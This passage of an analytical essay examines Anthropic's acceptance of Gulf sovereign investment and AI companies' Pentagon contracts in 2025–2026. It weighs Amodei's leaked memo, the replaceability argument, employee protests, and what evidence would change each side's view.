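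A separate board seems useful only if its members know what is happening and can act on it. The directors required by a special security agreement have a defined duty and access to the relevant facts. Crypto AG also had a board, but only one of its members knew that the CIA was involved.

Inspection has the best record. It protected the Swiss government's machines and the Navy's submarines, and outside cryptographers found the flaw in Dual EC. Unlike the Navy's auditors, who could withhold a certificate, the cryptographers could not make anyone remove the algorithm, and it stayed in use for another six years. The damage to trust was repairable once the problem was public. NIST dropped Dual EC in 2014, seven months after first advising against it, and Kostyuk and Landau found that the agency soon regained most of its standing as a source of international standards.

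Today's AI contracts most resemble Juniper's. The developers have many customers and their main investors are known, but outsiders can't read the terms that govern their safeguards. Google's reported duty to adjust its safety settings at the government's request is one such term. Juniper's engineers rightly objected to the Pentagon's condition in 2008, but they lost the argument inside the company. Outsiders couldn't support them because they didn't know the condition existed.

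## The argument that a careful company should accept the money

Anthropic's reasons for taking Gulf money became public almost at once, unlike Juniper's reasons for its Pentagon deal, because somebody leaked the July 2025 memo in which Amodei explained them to his staff. The memo is the best available statement of why a company that worries about dangerous AI might take capital from governments it distrusts. Companies defend military work with a similar argument, that somebody else will do it if they don't.

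### The 2024 refusal and the 2025 memo

When FTX's Anthropic shares were for sale in early 2024, Anthropic's founders could reject buyers, and they ruled out Saudi money on national-security grounds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. They evidently did not rule out money from Abu Dhabi. A company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, bought about five times as many shares as the trading firm Jane Street, according to figures in Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*.

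Kurko's description of the 2025 memo as an about-face overstates the change, because Anthropic already had a shareholder tied to Abu Dhabi. It is unclear why the company saw a security risk in Saudi investment but not in Abu Dhabi's. In 2025, Anthropic began seeking investment itself, from the UAE and Qatar.

Amodei's reasoning depends on four claims:

1. Staying at the frontier is much harder without Gulf capital.
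2. The world is better off with a careful company at the frontier.
3. An investor with a purely financial stake gets little leverage.
4. These benefits outweigh the harm of making bad rulers richer.

He hardly needed to persuade his own staff that a careful company is valuable, since that belief is why Anthropic exists. But his argument fails if the belief is wrong, because a company that made no difference to safety would have no special reason to stay at the frontier.

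The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes Amodei's admission in the memo that the investment would "enrich dictators", which he called "a real downside". He also expected Gulf investors to gain the soft power described earlier. But he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

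Tangermann, in *So Much for Ethical AI*, reports that Amodei still thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments the hardware that runs AI. He considered selling Claude in the region a "pure positive" as long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its usage policy. He expected accusations of hypocrisy and treated them mainly as a communications problem.

### Whether Anthropic needed the capital

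No one has published the Gulf funds' share of the 2026 rounds, but MGX's can be roughly estimated from its $20 billion gain. Adjusted for new shares, Anthropic's stock price had roughly quadrupled between the February round and the first day of trading, and risen about two-thirds since the May round.

| If MGX had bought all its shares in | It would have paid about |
|---|---|
| The February round | $7 billion |
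| The May round | $30 billion |

The true amount is probably closer to the lower figure. MGX already held some shares before February, and Zawya does not list it among the ten investors that led or co-led the May round. If MGX paid $10 billion in all, that is about 7% of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by October, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus. If Qatar's fund paid the same amount, the two funds together supplied about 14%.

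Anthropic could probably have found that money elsewhere by 2026. Fortune (2026) described "relentless demand" for the May round, when annualised revenue had reached $47 billion. The lead investors included American investment firms and GIC, Singapore's sovereign fund. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the money it had raised, so it could have returned everything the Gulf funds plausibly paid with little effect on its finances.

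The obvious reply is that the bills are not due yet. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz put Anthropic's compute commitments at about $800 billion. A supplier about to build a data centre for Anthropic wants to know that the company can pay for it, so cash is useful even before it is spent.

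Amodei also could not have known in July 2025 how easily Anthropic would raise money the following spring, so the claim that Gulf capital would help a lot was reasonable at the time. The claim is much harder to defend for the public offering. 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026) puts the proceeds at $81.3 billion, before the $26 billion private sale. Investors had ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer, and MGX still added to its stake, as Varghese reports.

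A company and its banks have considerable control over who gets shares in an offering, and Anthropic could have sold all the shares in this one without MGX. MGX could have bought shares anyway once they were trading, so excluding it from the offering would have been mostly symbolic. But if Anthropic accepted the money because it needed it, that reason had largely disappeared by November.

### Money that matters but gives no leverage

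Two of the memo's claims are in tension. If Anthropic needs a fund's money to stay at the frontier, the fund can threaten to withhold it, no matter how many votes its shares carry. The threat has no force if Anthropic can easily replace the fund, but in that case Anthropic doesn't need the fund.

Amodei can avoid this problem if Anthropic needs the Gulf's money as a whole but no single investor's. Suppose it must raise $100 billion and ten investors offer $10 billion each. Losing one would hurt, but Anthropic could survive it, so no single investor could demand much. This works only if the investors act separately. The Gulf funds are rivals in some ways, but they have joined the same bidding consortium before, and a political dispute could affect several at once.

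On this reasoning, Gulf money was riskiest for Anthropic in 2025, when the company had fewer alternatives, and became safer as Anthropic needed it less. That is somewhat reassuring about Anthropic's present position, but less so about a smaller developer that copies the argument for accepting the money. A company that is short of money will find the argument more persuasive, and acting on it will be more dangerous.

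### What a place at the frontier has achieved

The best evidence that a careful company improves matters comes from legislation. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped pass California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three concern transparency. A leading developer's support probably helps a legislator more than an advocacy group's, because the rest of the industry then finds it harder to claim that the rules are unworkable.

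It is hard to say how much Anthropic's support for SB 53 mattered. The bill might have passed anyway, and its requirements are modest. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) adds that Anthropic benefits from such rules. Amodei wants mandatory third-party testing for models above a computing-power threshold. Anthropic already does expensive testing, so the requirement would add less to its costs than to a startup's. The criticism is fair, but a rule can help the company that proposes it and still make AI safer.

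Being at the frontier gave Amodei an audience in Washington, but only limited influence, and it made Anthropic's products a target for controls. The day after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

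The argument also assumes that a careful company will moderate the race, so it matters whether Anthropic behaves differently from its rivals once it is at the frontier. Mowshowitz was fairly worried after reading its prospectus. In his reading, Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, and it will not slow frontier development on its own. Its central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to competitors if it fails.

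A month later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could catch up. Only a company with such models can do that, so the pause supports Amodei's side more strongly than policy essays do. But the pause covers only release, and a company can keep training models without releasing them. It has also lasted only a few days so far.

### Who benefits from the investment

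Even a $20 billion gain changes little about what Abu Dhabi can do, because the emirate could already afford any surveillance system on the market. If Anthropic had refused the investment, MGX would presumably have put the money into something else, quite possibly more shares in OpenAI or xAI. Enriching dictators is distasteful, but this investment probably does little extra harm.

Access to the product could matter more. Biddle found from internet records that G42 and MGX had both configured their servers so that staff could use tools such as Claude. The records don't show what staff use the tools for, and it may be routine work such as drafting emails. But Biddle also cites past reporting that tied G42 to ToTok, a messaging app that the Emirati government allegedly used for surveillance. A former G42 engineer told *Wired* that AI had analysed the app's calls and messages for suspicious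 activity.

The argument therefore depends heavily on Amodei's condition that Anthropic must enforce its usage policy. Outsiders cannot check whether it does so in the Gulf. G42 could have become a customer without MGX buying any shares, but the investment may make it more awkward for Anthropic to cut off a customer that shares a chairman with a large shareholder.

### If one company refuses, another will supply

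The argument for accepting military contracts is that the Pentagon will get its AI from somebody, so a company that refuses loses the contract and its say over how the military uses AI, without stopping the military from getting it. If the company that replaces it is less careful, refusing makes things worse. This argument does not depend on any claim about capital.

Events in 2026 supported the factual part of this argument. OpenAI signed its classified-network deal on the day the government banned Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon had announced moving at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. The department had an interest in making the switch look easy, but moving even one-third in under four months would have been quick.

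The Pentagon also said it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider". This makes a second refusal much less effective than the first. In February the Pentagon relied on Claude for classified work, so losing it was a nuisance. If a supplier withdrew now, the Pentagon would still have seven others.

Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the Pentagon, but it may have won some protection for people whose location data is on sale. OpenAI added its limit on purchased data on 2 March, three days after signing, and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer. Many OpenAI employees had signed open letters backing Anthropic's red lines, according to Fortune (2026). If Anthropic had quietly accepted the lawful-use clause, OpenAI would have had much less reason to tighten its wording in public.

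The same facts also support OpenAI's decision to sign, because a company outside the contract could not have added the new sentence to it. Perhaps the best result required one company to refuse and another to negotiate while the refusal was still embarrassing. That would be a poor plan to rely on, since it needs a company willing to lose the business.

OpenAI's request for common terms addresses the main weakness of the replaceability argument, which treats other companies' behaviour as fixed even though each company is watching the others. Each of the eight suppliers can truthfully say that its own refusal would change little, because seven others remain. But if all eight act on that reasoning, they supply the Pentagon on whatever terms it chooses, although together they could have insisted on a limit.

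However, the two leading candidates found it difficult to cooperate. In the message that leaked in March, Amodei called Altman's public statements "straight up lies", though he later apologised for the tone. Altman, apparently referring to Anthropic, said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms. He saw serving an elected government as both a duty and a way to shape the terms.

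Amodei too gives a reason besides replaceability. Soon after the ban, he told CBS News that America had to defend itself against autocratic adversaries such as China and Russia, as Fortune (2026) reported. If that is right, a careful company should want the military to have good models and should refuse only the uses it thinks are dangerous. Anthropic's conduct fits this view better than it fits the idea that someone else would have done the work anyway.

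### Refusals and protests in 2026

Google reportedly turned down the Pentagon too, by withdrawing from a contest to develop drone swarms. It also let the military use Gemini for any lawful purpose, so a company can evidently decline to build a particular weapon even after giving up its say over how the military uses its general model. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have retaliated. But leaving a contest is much less provocative than refusing, as Anthropic did, to renew a deal on the Secretary's terms, and it doesn't inconvenience anyone who already depends on the product.

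More than 600 Google employees signed the letter against the classified deal, but management went ahead with the deal anyway. The successful protest against Project Maven had involved thousands, and the difference in numbers probably mattered. In 2018 Google could also leave a controversial project without appearing to fall behind, whereas by spring 2026 its closest competitors were already on classified networks.

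Resignations at OpenAI over its Pentagon deal did not end the deal. An employee who resigns gives up influence inside the company for one moment of public attention, and the replaceability argument applies to staff as well, since OpenAI can hire other engineers. It applies less to the few people whose skills are scarce or who know something the public doesn't. The open letters at OpenAI came from employees who stayed, and the contract's wording changed afterward. Without an internal record, it is unclear whether executives were responding to their staff, the press or their own lawyers.

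Protest seems to have been most effective at changing the wording of military contracts and least effective at changing whether companies sell to the military at all. This is roughly what one would expect, because a company gives up very little by adding a sentence to a contract but could lose a customer and influence in Washington by leaving defence work.

### The case against taking part

Critics worry that a series of reasonable decisions can lead a company to a position it would have rejected if it had been proposed all at once. This worry doesn't depend on proof that Abu Dhabi or the Pentagon has dictated a safety policy.

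Critics of this argument can point to Anthropic's record, in which each new concession looked small next to the previous one. The company turned down Saudi money in 2024, sought Gulf investment in 2025 because it needed capital, and was still selling shares to MGX in November 2026, when it no longer needed the capital. It also gave up most of its limits on military use before its dispute with the Pentagon became public.

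Amodei's June essay, which called for a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, might be another example. The exception in Anthropic's Pentagon contract was not limited to domestic use, and Fudan University's analysis suggests that he was trying to mend relations with the administration. He may instead have thought that Congress would never pass a broader ban. He had also objected to autonomous weapons abroad largely because models were unreliable, and unreliability is a poor basis for a permanent law.

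Still, a critic who thinks that every concession leads to the next has to explain why Anthropic has kept some limits. It refused to give up two exceptions and accepted heavy losses to keep them. It also seems to have respected the memo's limit on hardware, since it is not among the American companies cleared to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence.

The objection about credibility is harder to answer. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told Biddle that Abu Dhabi's part-ownership made Anthropic's warnings about authoritarian AI look like "a cynical policy position". Freedom House, which rates political freedom, gives the UAE 18 points out of 100. Anthropic asks legislators and the public to trust its judgement about dangers that they can't assess themselves, and an investor like this gives them a reason not to, even though its warnings about repressive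 governments may still be correct.

Amodei was too quick to call this a communications problem, but the damage so far looks limited. SB 53 became law with Anthropic's support two months after the memo leaked, and the company's sales grew enormously. More damage may come later, in a dispute where Anthropic can offer no evidence beyond its word.

The most serious objection is that each company justifies changing its position by citing its competitors, which justify their own changes in the same way. Amodei blamed the United States for failing to stop companies from competing for Gulf favour, and wrote that without a common position "we're now stuck with it as an individual company". He was probably right that one company's refusal would not have changed the industry. But once Anthropic took the money, every other developer could point out that even the most safety-conscious company had done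 so. Google also cited competition when it defended dropping its weapons pledge, and OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote clauses about competitors into their safety frameworks.

A careful company can escape this situation only by making a sacrifice before its rivals do, or by getting a rule that binds them all. Anthropic has made such a sacrifice twice, with its refusal in February and its pause in November. It has also worked for common rules on testing and transparency, but there is no public sign that it has pressed for one on investment by foreign governments. That omission is strange if Amodei meant it when he wrote that he wished Anthropic "weren't in this position".

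### What would change each side's mind

People who accept Amodei's argument should give it up if records show that Anthropic granted a Gulf fund something it would have refused another investor. They should also reconsider if the company keeps selling large blocks of shares to Gulf governments while other buyers offer the same price, because the argument depends on Anthropic needing the Gulf money. The present pause is a better test than either because outsiders can observe it. If Anthropic ended the pause as soon as a competitor released a stronger model, without having made progress on its safeguards, the claim that a careful company behaves differently at the frontier would be hard to defend.

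Critics should soften their criticism if Anthropic maintains the pause after a rival's release and loses customers by doing so. A documented case of Anthropic refusing a request from MGX or Qatar, and then raising its next funding round without them, would answer most of the worry about soft power.

The contracts could resolve much of the argument over defence work. If Google's and xAI's later agreements contain OpenAI's March wording, that would be good evidence that Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's negotiation improved the terms for everybody. If only OpenAI obtained that wording, and the Pentagon never enforced it, the companies that signed gained little from cooperating beyond the business.
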